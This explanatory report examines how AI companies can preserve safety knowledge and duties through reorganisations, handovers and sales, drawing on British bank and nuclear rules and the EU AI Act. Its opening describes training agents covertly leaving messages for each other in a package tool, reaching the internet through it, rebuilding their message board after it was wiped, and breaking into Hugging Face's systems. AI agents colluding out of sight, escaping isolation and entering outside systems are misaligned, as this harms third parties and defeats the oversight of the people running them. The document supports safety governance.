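During training in May, agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a tool OpenAI used to supply them with software packages. They also found a way to reach the internet through it. An internal team saw some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed Artifactory, and the next day the company opened a security incident. The people who led the response did not know about the agents' message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. They treated the crash as a security fault, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the tool, which happened to wipe the notes. OpenAI then restarted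 its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents had built a new message board, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

Someone received the finding in May, which met the first of the five conditions for action. In July, the people with the authority and means to act had a different piece of the evidence, which on its own looked like an ordinary security problem. A one-page note from the team that watched the agents in May might have stopped the tests from restarting.

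The warning went astray in May and early July, while OpenAI had a separate team for catastrophic risks, so the disbanding of Preparedness reported in August should not be blamed. The case suggests checking, after a reorganisation, whether the people who respond to an emergency can find out what another team noticed six weeks earlier, which is harder if that team no longer exists.

### Inside the research teams or apart from them

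Chen argues in his memo for putting safety staff inside research. He wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, so its problems coordinating safety work were bigger than ever. In a statement to Wired he added that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. A safety researcher who sits with the people training a model can object to a plan in its first week, but one who first sees the model two weeks before launch can do little except delay it, which will annoy her colleagues.

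With a central team, warnings can also be "filed rather than acted on", as The Next Web puts it, and assessments can be written by people who don't work closely with the models. The truck factor is another reason to spread the work across research groups. If six people in three groups understand the biology tests, the company can lose one of them more safely than if two people in a central team do.

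Critics of the change say a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to block a product, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Its members' pay and promotion depend on managers who want the model to succeed. Risks also don't always fit within one subject. The Hugging Face attack involved hacking skill, agents that conspired with one another and a badly isolated test. A company that divides its safety work into cyber, biology and self-improvement could have trouble deciding who was responsible for it.

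Events since July give some support to each side. OpenAI slowed the development of its Astra model in August over its cyber capabilities, and later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so the company can still delay a model under the new arrangement. But it had just had a very embarrassing summer, with regulators and politicians watching, and might have paused under almost any reporting structure. The Next Web noted in August that OpenAI had not said who made the decision. A safety finding made shortly before a profitable launch, when the company is under less scrutiny, would be a better test.

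Someone who inherits a finding needs to know who took over each of the old team's tasks, and somebody whose job doesn't depend on the launch needs the power to stop it. These two things probably matter more to that person than where the safety staff sit in the company, and a company can arrange both with either structure.

### What the EU Code requires

Commitment 8 of the EU Code requires signatories to name the people responsible for a model's risks, give them adequate resources, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. Measure 8.1 divides the responsibility for risk into four parts.

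| Responsibility | What it involves | Arrangement the Code presumes sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risks, such as the head of research, with parts delegated to managers below them |
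| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking on them, including by assessing risks | At least one executive who does not also run research, product development or another core activity that may create the risks |
| Assurance | Telling the board or independent body whether all of this is adequate | A head of internal audit or someone similar, with an audit function behind them and outside help as appropriate |

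The first two columns show what is required. A signatory must define all four responsibilities and allocate them across the levels of its organisation, from the board to the operational teams, in a way that suits its structure. A company that adopts the arrangements in the third column, as appropriate for its risks, can presume that it has satisfied the measure. A company that chooses other arrangements must be ready to show that they also satisfy it. Smaller companies have simpler options.

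The Code says the monitoring executive "must not" also run research or product, but this rule appears in the list of arrangements that qualify a signatory for the presumption. A signatory that combined the two jobs would therefore lose the presumption without automatically breaking the Code.

OpenAI has signed the Code, and Glaese's new title covers both research and safety. She would fit the Code's description of a risk owner very well. If she were also the only executive responsible for support and monitoring, OpenAI could not rely on the presumption for that part. But neither her title nor press reports show whom OpenAI has given each role under the Code, and another executive may do the monitoring. No authority has found a breach.

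The Code's preferred structure has both an owner and a separate monitor, so it draws on both sides of the argument about where safety staff belong. Measure 8.1 describes who should hold each responsibility but doesn't specify what the old holder must hand over to the new one, which is a weakness for a company that keeps reorganising.

Outside assessors might provide some continuity, since they can remember what the company said last year. In November OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would become "embedded assessors". Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said this was much less than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. According to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees,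 and none can read internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. An assessor trying to find out what happened to a disbanded team's work would need to talk to its former members, who may not be on the list.

### How British banks hand over a job

Britain's financial regulators have written the handover rule that the Code lacks. After the banking crisis, a parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that top bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions, an example of the problem of many hands. Parliament replaced the old system with the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and later extended to cover insurers and most other financial firms.

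A person needs a regulator's approval before taking one of the listed senior jobs at a bank. The bank must submit a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person is answerable for, and must revise it when the job changes significantly. It also keeps a responsibilities map, which shows how the whole firm is managed, who reports to whom and who holds each responsibility. Comparing the statements with the map should reveal any task that no manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for the area where the breach occurred, provided it can show that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

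When a senior manager leaves, the bank must take all reasonable steps to give the successor the information and material she could reasonably expect to have in order to do the job properly. This includes details of unresolved breaches, actual or possible, and of concerns the regulator has raised. According to the guidance, the material should include judgement and opinion as well as facts and figures, and the predecessor might write a handover note. The bank must have a handover policy and keep a record of the steps it took. Under the rules as first written, a stand-in could cover an unexpected absence for up to 12 weeks without the regulator's approval.

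If OpenAI had worked under such a rule in July 2026, Jain would have been entitled to a list of the safety findings still open when Heidecke left, and to know which ones worried Heidecke. The list might have included the agents' message board if the team that saw the board in May had told Heidecke about it.

The evidence that the regime changed behaviour is encouraging but weak. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. But firms have reasons to tell their supervisor that its rules work. The regime also applied to every bank from the same day, so there is no comparable group of British banks without it, and its effects are hard to separate from those of other changes after the crisis. In 2019, a review of banks by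 the other regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, found that many firms couldn't explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business.

Penalties have been rare, but one is relevant to AI companies. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not made sure that TSB got enough assurance that its supplier was ready to run the system. The fine did not come until 2023, even though his statement of responsibilities left little doubt that this was his job.

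The comparison with AI has limits. A British bank needs permission to operate and approval for its senior managers, but an AI company can appoint a head of safety without a regulator's consent. Banks also know roughly what a head of credit risk does, while an AI company may have to write a statement of responsibilities for a job that is less than a year old and will soon change. Even banks found the regime's paperwork heavy, so in 2025 the British government and both regulators proposed to cut it.

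### Treating a reorganisation as a safety change

Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who wrote OpenAI's launch reports until he resigned, thinks AI companies should learn from nuclear engineering and aviation. He mostly meant their redundancy and rigour. The nuclear industry also has a rule about reorganisations.

Licence Condition 36, which applies to every licensed nuclear site in Britain, requires the operator to keep enough money and staff to run the site safely, and to control any change to its organisation or resources that may affect safety. The operator must classify each such change by how much it matters for safety and justify it in writing. For significant changes, it may have to send the justification to the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The regulator can order the operator to halt a change, and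 the operator then can't resume it without consent.

To judge a change, the operator needs to know what it is starting from. It therefore keeps a "nuclear baseline", a description of the posts, staff numbers and skills it needs to operate safely. A manager who wants to remove a post has to show where its duties will go. The regulator also expects operators to watch for small changes that do no harm one by one but add up. (Operators have a separate permanent function, the design authority, to look after knowledge of the plant itself.)

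Dounreay, a nuclear research site on the north coast of Scotland, shows how a series of reorganisations can weaken an operator without any single one being the mistake. After a mechanical digger cut a power cable there in May 1998, inspectors audited the whole site. They found that years of reorganisation and contracting out had so weakened the operator's management and technical base that it was poorly placed to dismantle the site safely, which was its main job. They made 143 recommendations.

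Suppose an AI company with a rule like this wanted to divide a team of 30 among three research groups. It would first list the team's tasks: run the biology tests before each launch, keep the thresholds up to date, answer outside testers, and review a certain filter in June. Each task would need a new holder with the time and skill to do it. Somebody with no stake in the reorganisation would check the list, and the old team would carry on until the new holders had shown they could do the work. If none of the new holders had time to answer outside testers, the company would find out while the old team was still answering them.

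An AI company would rightly object that it changes far faster than a power station. A nuclear operator can spend months on a change because the reactor will be much the same afterwards, whereas OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the same week that it announced its new safety structure. But the condition already allows for this by grading changes, so moving one engineer might need only a short form, while splitting a team that can hold back a launch would need a full justification. A regulator would have more trouble setting the staffing baseline, because nobody has experience with frontier AI models comparable to the decades nuclear inspectors have spent learning how many people it takes to run a reactor.

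The rule would also miss some departures, because it covers only changes the company plans. Employees can resign at any time, and many can leave at once when a rival buys the company or hires its best researchers. The company would still have a duty to keep enough staff, but it couldn't force anyone to stay.

### When the promise changes too

A new head of safety can take over all of their predecessor's tasks after the company has changed its safety commitments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will handle the risks of more capable models. The first version, published in September 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing training or deployment if its safeguards could not keep up with what its models could do. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause over inadequate safeguards if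 it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that tests had not shown as clearly as it once hoped whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and that governments had been slow to impose rules on all developers. It replaced the old commitment with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for its safeguards, and regular Risk Reports on its models.

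A pause by one company might indeed achieve little, and a company that no longer means to keep a promise does better to withdraw it openly than to break it quietly. But the promise was supposed to withstand competition, and anyone who had relied on it learned that it lasted only until Anthropic changed its mind. Anthropic has since accepted more outside scrutiny. According to The Wall Street Journal, it agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, "employee-like access" to its systems, excluding some categories of information such as model designs.

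A tester might report in January that a model has passed a dangerous threshold and that the safeguards aren't ready. Under the policy at that time, the person who receives the report has to stop the work. If the policy has changed by March, the same person receiving the same report may have to ask how far the company is ahead of its rivals, a business question the tester can't answer. Her duty has changed even though no one has left and the finding is the same. A decision record should therefore state which version of the policy applied. Otherwise, a successor may think her predecessor ignored a rule that didn't exist yet, or may keep following a rule that has been dropped.

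The law lets developers rewrite such policies, within limits. A signatory of the EU Code has to record how and why it changed its safety framework and give the AI Office the new version. California requires the largest developers to publish a materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Neither the AI Office nor California has to approve the change first. In Britain, once the nuclear regulator has approved an operator's arrangements for controlling reorganisations, the operator can't change them without the regulator's approval.

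## A permanent function that holds the design knowledge

Even with a good handover, some knowledge can be lost when one head of safety replaces another. If the post changes hands every four years, it will have ten holders over the 40-year life of a nuclear reactor. The nuclear industry addresses this problem with a design authority, a permanent function in the company that operates a plant. It must keep the knowledge needed to maintain the plant's design and its basis for safety. Its staff also change, but maintaining this knowledge is their main job, not just a task they do before leaving.

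### A machine that outlives its designers

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life* (2003), known as INSAG-19, explains that several generations of staff will work on a reactor, because it typically runs for 40 years and its owner may extend that by decades. World Nuclear Association's *Implementation of the Design Authority Within a Nuclear Operating Organization* (2017) adds that the plant will probably outlast the careers of the designers' staff too.

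Many firms share the design of a nuclear plant. One supplies the reactor, another the steam generators, another the electrical systems. When the plant opens, they give the operator most of their detailed knowledge in documents, but the IAEA's experts warned that this transfer is never complete. Much of the specialised knowledge stays with the designers, and over the following decades some of these firms may close or be bought by other companies.

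Meanwhile the plant keeps changing. Parts age, software becomes obsolete, and owners want more power from the same reactor. An operator that doesn't fully understand the design may change a procedure, or order a slightly different spare part, without seeing how this affects safety. INSAG-19 recommends that the operator set up a design authority as soon as it takes control of the plant. The design authority must approve every design change, have formal access to all the knowledge behind the design, and recover that knowledge if the company has lost it.

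### What the British regulator expects

*Design Authority Capability* (2025), a guide from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), sets out what ONR inspectors should look for in a design authority. The guide describes good practice and is not itself law, but ONR does check design authorities. It examined the applicant's before licensing Sizewell C, a planned English power station with two reactors.

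ONR expects the design authority to be independent of operations, because the people who run a plant have an interest in keeping it running. Its head should report to the company's board, directly or through an executive director. The company can put the work in one department or divide it among several, as long as one person oversees all of it. The design authority also needs succession plans for anyone who alone has a particular skill, and a plan for losing such a person unexpectedly.

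The design authority can reject a proposed change to the design. It also decides on "concessions", which let a supplier deliver a part that doesn't quite meet the specification. If it thinks the plant is running unsafely, it can recommend that operations change or stop, but ONR does not expect it to have the power to order this. It therefore has more power to prevent a new danger than to end an existing one, and many safety findings concern systems that are already running.

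The operations department should ordinarily own the safety case. ONR reasons that the case should belong to the people directly responsible for safety. That might have helped at RAF Kinloss, where hardly anyone knew that the Nimrod had a safety case. The design authority must understand the safety case and regularly review whether it and the design are still adequate. At a new plant, the design authority may own the safety case until an operations department exists to take it over.

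### What a design authority has to know

ONR lists eight kinds of knowledge as a minimum. It had reactors in mind, so the AI equivalents in this table are inference.

| What ONR expects a design authority to know | Possible equivalent for an AI model (inference) |
|---|---|
| Why the design is as it is | Why the team chose its training data, safeguards and thresholds, and what it rejected |
| The experiments and research behind the design | The results of trial runs, including failed ones |
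| What the design had to achieve, including safety goals and legal requirements | The intended uses, and the risks that the company promised to limit |
| The specifications and limits that resulted | The conditions of safe use, such as which filters must stay on |
| The calculations showing that the design is adequate, and how to reproduce them | The safety tests, with everything needed to run them again |
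| How the designers checked their work | How the testers knew that their tests could detect the danger |
| The assumptions made at every stage | Who would use the model, in which languages and with which tools |
| What experience of running the plant implies for the design | What complaints and incidents reveal about the model |

The first item is the design rationale. An engineer who knows why a pipe has a certain thickness can tell whether a thinner one would work. If she has only the drawing, she must guess or keep the original thickness.

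The calculations matter because someone may need to redo them. IAEA's *Design Basis Reconstitution for Long Term Operation of Nuclear Power Plants*, published in 2023, describes a building with a large water tank in its roof, which would spray water to condense escaping steam after an accident. The original designers used a computer model they considered cautious to calculate the load the water would put on the tank in an earthquake. Better software later showed that the load could exceed the limits they had used, and the operator had to add a baffle plate to break up the waves. If the operator had kept only the conclusion that the tank was strong enough, it would have had no calculations to check.

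### Designers outside the company

Few operators have all this knowledge themselves, so ONR allows them to assign detailed work to "responsible designers". These are outside firms, often the ones that designed the equipment, with a contractual duty to maintain their specialised knowledge of it. The design authority can make a firm responsible for the steam generators, for example, but it can't delegate overall responsibility for the design.

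The design authority therefore has to be an intelligent customer, meaning that it knows enough to judge the specialist work it buys. When a responsible designer reports that a steam generator is safe for another ten years, the design authority must understand the result and what it implies for the rest of the plant. The Nimrod team was not an intelligent customer, because it didn't read its contractor's reports carefully. The knowledgeable people needn't all be employees, since ONR accepts contractors who have trained with the operator and work to its rules as if they were its own staff.

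ONR also says that plant managers and responsible designers should not settle matters between themselves without the design authority. *Design Safety Assurance* (2023) adds that the design authority should take part in all of ONR's own dealings with responsible designers. If ONR asked a responsible designer directly, it would get the answer sooner, but the operator would learn nothing from the exchange.

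ONR expects the operator to have a contingency plan for losing a responsible designer. Inspectors should check that the operator has protected its access to the designer's knowledge in case of insolvency, a takeover or a merger. ONR leaves the details to the operator, but a sensible plan might include a right to copies of the calculations and the name of another firm that could take over the work. The design authority must then check the new firm's competence especially carefully, because a firm that didn't design the equipment may be able to run the calculations without knowing why its predecessor chose them.

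### A blocked strainer

In 1992 a safety valve opened by mistake at Barsebäck, a Swedish nuclear plant. The IAEA reports that the discharge knocked insulation loose inside the reactor's containment building. The debris ended up in the pool that supplies water for emergency cooling, where it clogged the strainers and weakened one of the cooling systems. The plant's safety analysis had considered loose insulation and concluded that it would not threaten these systems.

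If a British operator with a similar reactor heard about this finding today, it should pass the finding through its organisation roughly as follows. The steps combine expectations from different parts of ONR's guide.

1. The news reaches the design authority, which must have arrangements for learning from other companies' experience as well as its own.
2. Its staff look up what the designers assumed about insulation and strainers. They ask the responsible designer to redo the calculation with the new evidence, and judge for themselves whether the result is believable.
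3. If the strainers could clog, the design authority recommends running the plant differently or shutting it down. Operations may disagree, so the operator should already have a procedure for settling the dispute, and the head of the design authority can take the matter to the board.
4. The company decides what to do. If its engineers propose larger strainers, the design authority approves or rejects the design.
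5. Operations revises the safety case, and the design authority records the change and the reasons for it.

This covers four of the five conditions for acting on a safety finding, but not the deadline. ONR's guide sets no time limit for the design authority to answer, so a slow investigation could leave the plant running with strainers that may not work.

Forsmark, another Swedish plant, checked its own safety analysis after Barsebäck and found similar problems. They were less serious, partly because Forsmark was better able to flush its strainers clean. But its managers wondered what else in the analysis might be wrong, and decided to reconstruct the reasons for the plant's design.

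### Rebuilding lost records

Forsmark began with a trial on the reactor core and its fuel, then started the main project in 1995. The company that had built the plant wrote reports on each safety function, such as emergency cooling, and traced the requirements down to individual components. Forsmark's engineers checked the reports against the actual plant. Most reports went through three versions. The managers also hoped younger staff at both companies would learn the design by doing this work.

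The project took until 1999. Specialists were often busy with other work, and in the trial people lost sight of the big picture among the details. The final reports listed the remaining problems, but solving them was not part of the project. Forsmark did not begin using the documents as it had intended until years later.

The IAEA warns that trying to restore the records for all of a plant's systems will probably fail. It reports that this has almost always cost too much, and that the plants that needed it closed. In most of those cases, regulators had already withdrawn the licence because the records were lost. The IAEA advises restoring records for the systems that matter most for safety and those that cause trouble every day. It also advises finding out why the company lost the records, because otherwise it will lose them again.

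A design authority can also fail when it has access to the records it needs. In another IAEA example, an operator replaced the equipment that controlled the motors for emergency cooling. The new parts had the right shape and function, and the design authority approved them, but nobody had told the contractor how quickly the equipment had to switch to emergency power. The new equipment took more than 140 milliseconds instead of 100 and failed its start-up test. Nobody had known to ask for parts with the original timing, which the manufacturer could have supplied as a special order.

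### Operators that buy a finished plant

Some operators would struggle to provide even a competent design authority. World Nuclear Association's *Design Knowledge and Design Change Management in the Operation of Nuclear Fleets* points to operators that are small, new or the first in their country. An operator may also buy a "turnkey" plant, which the vendor delivers complete and ready to run, so the operator's engineers never had to learn why the vendor made its design choices. A paper by an industry task force, *Design change management in regulation of nuclear fleets* (2012), calls the requirement for complete design knowledge "difficult to achieve".

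Vendors may also regard their calculations as trade secrets. The World Nuclear Association recommends that companies operating similar reactors pool their experience and involve the original designers in changes. A small operator can learn a lot this way, but it still needs someone who can judge whether another plant's solution would work in its own.

A business that builds a product on someone else's AI model is much like the buyer of a turnkey plant. It may understand its customers well but not know why the model refuses one question and answers another.

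### A design authority for an AI company

INSAG-19 and ONR's guide are about nuclear plants, so applying them to AI is an inference. An AI company's design authority would be a small permanent team, separate from the people who train and sell models, with direct access to the board. It would keep an exact copy of every version still in use, along with its tests and the reasons for its design. Nobody could change a model, a filter or a safety threshold without the team's approval. For Larch, the fictional chatbot, the team would have stopped the Spanish launch until somebody had tested the filter for children's medicines in Spanish.

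A team that received everyone's observations might also have connected the warnings that separate OpenAI teams had before the attack on Hugging Face. It could equally have missed the connection, just as the people who approved the slow switches missed the timing.

The design authority at an AI company should probably have more power to stop operations than its nuclear counterpart. A reactor operator has good reason to keep the final decision on a shutdown, because the reactor produces no electricity while the operator investigates. An AI company can often restrict one feature within hours and restore it just as quickly if the alarm was false, so it could let the design authority restrict a feature for a few days while the board decides. Customers who depended on the feature would complain, so the company would have to say in advance what evidence would justify a restriction.

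The case for a design authority depends on how long a system lasts compared with how long the people who understand it stay, so it can apply to a model that the company will soon replace as well as to a machine that runs for 40 years. Dylan Scandinaro, for example, led OpenAI's Preparedness team for only about five months. Filters, training data and tests can also pass from one model to the next, so the reasons for them may matter long after the first model has gone. The design authority could look after a whole family of models instead of starting again with each release. For a model that the company withdraws after six months and never builds on, a good decision record is probably enough.

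A more serious difficulty is that no calculation explains a model's behaviour. An engineer can calculate the load on a tank before an earthquake, but an AI tester can only try many questions and see what the model does. A design authority can't supply an explanation that the builders never had, but it can keep the tests repeatable and record what they were supposed to show. Most of the other knowledge on ONR's list doesn't depend on such a calculation. When better testing methods appear, the authority can apply them to an exact copy of the old model, much as the nuclear operator recalculated the load on its tank. But its vetoes would rest on weaker evidence than a nuclear engineer's, and a head of product who wanted to launch would find them easier to dispute.

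Cost is another problem, because experienced safety researchers are expensive and a company may not want to pay some of them to look after models it has already sold. ONR matches its scrutiny to the size of the hazard, and also considers how new and uncertain a design is. On the same principle, a company with a simple chatbot for booking restaurants might need one person part-time, and the developer of a model that can attack computer networks might need a team. IAEA's experience suggests that keeping knowledge is cheaper than recovering it, but this is weaker evidence for AI, because a company can retire a model far more easily than a power station. Keeping the knowledge saves money only if the company wants to keep using the model or something built from it.

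The design authority is part of the company that operates the plant, and this is the hardest part of the comparison to apply to AI. The AI developer has the design knowledge, and a business that uses its model may receive little more than access and some instructions. Requiring each such business to have a design authority would create thousands of them, most with almost no design knowledge to maintain.

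The nuclear industry had particular reasons for choosing the operator to keep the design knowledge. IAEA's experts explained that regulators hold the operator responsible for both design and operation, and that in most countries only the operator is liable for damage from an accident. Each plant also tends to be a unique combination of equipment and site, and its designers often work together only for that project. These last two reasons hardly apply to a model that one developer supplies to thousands of customers.

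Aviation is a better guide here. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear plant design needs blue sky approach*, an aircraft's original designer always takes part in the response to safety findings, whereas nuclear vendors have no continuing responsibility for their reactors' designs. American nuclear rules also lean slightly towards the designer. Under the text that the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, reproduces, the original design organisation must approve changes unless the applicant has named another. INSAG-19 anticipated that the industry would move closer to the aviation model if companies built many identical reactors. Copies of a hosted AI model are likewise identical until somebody modifies them.

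It therefore seems best to make the AI developer the design authority and expect large users to be intelligent customers. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes can't explain how the model was trained, but it can employ somebody who understands the test results and knows when to ask for more. A company that fine-tunes the model would need its own record of what it changed and why.

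The disadvantage of this is that if an AI developer goes bankrupt, its design authority closes with it, while the hospital still has the model in its wards. A nuclear operator still has a design authority if the firm that designed its reactor goes bankrupt and, if it has followed ONR's advice, a plan.

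## What happens to the duty when a developer is sold, emptied of staff or closed

When an AI developer goes bankrupt, its design authority disappears. Users can also lose a developer when another company buys it or only its model, when a rival hires its founders, or when the developer publishes a model for anyone to download or switches it off. People can still find dangers in the system after any of these events, and then it matters who has the duty to act, who has the records and who can change the system.

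| What happens | Who has the duty | Who has the records | Who can change the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A buyer takes over the whole company | The same company, or the one it merged into | The same company | The same company, if enough staff stay |
| A buyer takes only the system | In the EU, usually the buyer once it sells the system under its own name | The buyer has what the contract covers, and the seller may keep the rest | The buyer |
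| Another firm hires the founders and licenses the technology | The original company | The original company | The original company, with fewer people who know how |
| The developer becomes insolvent | The developer until it closes, then a buyer or nobody | An administrator, a buyer or an EU representative | Whoever gets the model and can afford to run it |
| The developer releases the weights | The developer, for the version it released | The developer, apart from what it publishes | Anyone, but only their own copy |
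| The organisation using the system withdraws it | That organisation, for the harm already done | That organisation and its supplier | Nobody needs to, but past decisions may need correcting |

These are the usual outcomes, and a contract or a national law can change most of them.

### Buying the whole company

Legally, a sale is the simplest case. If the buyer acquires the developer's shares, the developer remains the same legal person, with the same duties and files. If the two companies merge, the surviving company normally takes on the duties of both. A regulator can continue an investigation it has already started.

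In February 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI, half of whose founding team had already left. The deal gave SpaceX control of Grok, the computers that ran it and whatever the builders had written down, but it didn't bring back the people who had resigned. Ofcom's investigation of X continued. SpaceXAI, as the AI company is now called, restricted the standalone Grok in Britain, which showed that the new owner had the authority and the means to change the system. But its ability to explain why Grok had made the images depended on which engineers were still there.

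A buyer has the most influence before it signs. It can ask for a list of open safety findings and make the sale conditional on certain engineers staying for a year. After the deal closes, the buyer can only ask former staff to help as a favour or pay them to help.

### Buying only the system

A buyer can also take the model, the code and the customers without buying the company itself. In American law, a buyer of assets generally doesn't take on the seller's liabilities unless it agrees to or is really the same business under a new name. The seller is still liable, but it may soon have no staff and little money.

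The EU's AI Act takes a different approach to high-risk systems, because the duty depends on what someone does with the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
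- makes a "substantial modification" to such a system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that buys a program for sorting job applications and sells it under its own name is the provider, even if it changes nothing else. If it also bought the old brand and kept using it, it is presumably still the provider, since the brand is now its own, but Article 25 doesn't mention the sale of a brand or a company. The buyer and seller can agree by contract to divide the obligations differently.

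The second rule is harder to apply after the builders have left. In the amended Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. To tell whether a change counts, the buyer has to know what the first provider planned. In June 2026, the AI Office was still writing guidelines on substantial modification and on how suppliers and customers share responsibility, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by CERRE, a Brussels think tank.

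When someone else becomes the provider of a system, the first provider no longer holds that role but must still cooperate. Under the 2026 amendments, this includes giving the new provider technical documentation good enough to check compliance, telling it about known limitations and failure modes, and giving it technical access for purposes such as testing.

This comes closer to a real handover than anything in the EU Code. But the company can pass on only the failure modes that somebody knows about, and if the testers left two years ago, its list may be very short even if it is honest. The duty is also useless if the first provider no longer exists, and it doesn't apply at all if the first provider clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A small firm that ignores such a statement and turns an ordinary chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants has all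 the duties of a provider but no right to the documents.

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts, including the AI model. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The provider could also use it to arrange for a third party to hold copies of the model and its tests, and release them if the supplier closes. Software buyers have long made such arrangements, known as escrow, for source code. A supplier would be more reluctant to deposit the weights of a very capable model, because anyone who stole them could use the model.

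### How much change makes a new provider

Article 25 covers AI systems, but the Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) say this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risk that the most capable models pose. As a rough guide, a modification meets this test if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

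Suppose a developer trained a model with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and a customer fine-tunes it with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The customer has used about 8% of the original amount, which is below the one-third threshold of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the customer doesn't become the provider.

The answer changes if the customer doesn't know how much computing power the developer used and can't estimate it. The European Commission (2025) then sets the limit at a third of the Act's threshold for the most capable models, which is a third of 10<sup>25</sup>, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. This puts the same customer over the limit. (For other general-purpose models, the fallback limit is a third of 10<sup>23</sup>.) If a developer closes without leaving a record of how much computing power it used, its customer could therefore acquire a provider's duties without having done anything differently.

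A customer that becomes the provider of one of the most capable models must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must document only its own changes and the data it used for them. That is reasonable while the original developer still documents the rest. After the developer has closed, the new provider must assess the risks of the whole model but may have documentation only for its own changes.

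Most customers will stay far below the limit, as the Commission intended, because it didn't want to treat every small adjustment as a new model. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, because someone can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests with a tiny fraction of the computing power its developer used. The Commission could reasonably reply that the one-third figure is only indicative and that removing the safeguards significantly changes the systemic risk. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

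The rules work least well when the developer has closed and every customer is under the limit, because the model then has no provider. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, a customer that built such a system on the model will have to correct that system. If the system is an ordinary chatbot for a shop, there may be no one with a duty to correct the model.

### Hiring the people and leaving the company

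Since 2024, large technology companies have sometimes hired a startup's founders and much of its staff and paid to license its technology. The startup still exists, so it keeps its duties and its documents, but it has lost the knowledge it needs to carry out those duties.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Inflection, and almost all the staff of the company, which made the chatbot Pi. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, mostly for access to Inflection's models and for legal protection. Inflection remained a separate company and shifted from serving the public to serving businesses.

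Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, investigated the arrangements and describes them in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Microsoft's licence to Inflection's technology was non-exclusive, so Inflection could keep using it. Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claims against Microsoft for hiring the staff. Microsoft also agreed to lend some of those staff back to Inflection for engineering and technical support during a transition period.

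That last agreement is worth copying because, if a user had reported a serious flaw in Pi the following month, Inflection could have asked one of the people who built it. A better agreement would also require the lent engineers to help with any safety finding, even at an inconvenient time, and would last as long as Inflection kept the old model in service.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had in effect acquired Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots. It reasoned that the development team is central to such a business because the technology soon becomes obsolete without further development, and that hiring a team with the relevant know-how can count as a merger even without other assets. (It cleared the deal because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.) Under the AI Act, Inflection was still the provider of Pi, so a safety regulator with a question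 about Pi would have had to start with Inflection, even though the team with the know-how had moved to Microsoft.

After her son died, a mother sued Character.AI, whose founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on a chatbot model called LaMDA. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, summarises her allegations, which the judge had to take as true at that stage. In 2021 Google refused to release LaMDA to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. The founders left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later. In August 2024 the company announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its model and included Google hiring the founders and several key employees.

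Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had become dependent on the company's chatbots, had died by suicide that February, about five months before the deal. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, both founders and Google in October, after the founders had returned to Google. Her claims included wrongful death and the sale of a defective product.

All the defendants argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech and that the app was not legally a product. Google also said that it had neither made nor distributed the app and had only invested in the company and sold it services. The founders also said that a Florida court had no power over them.

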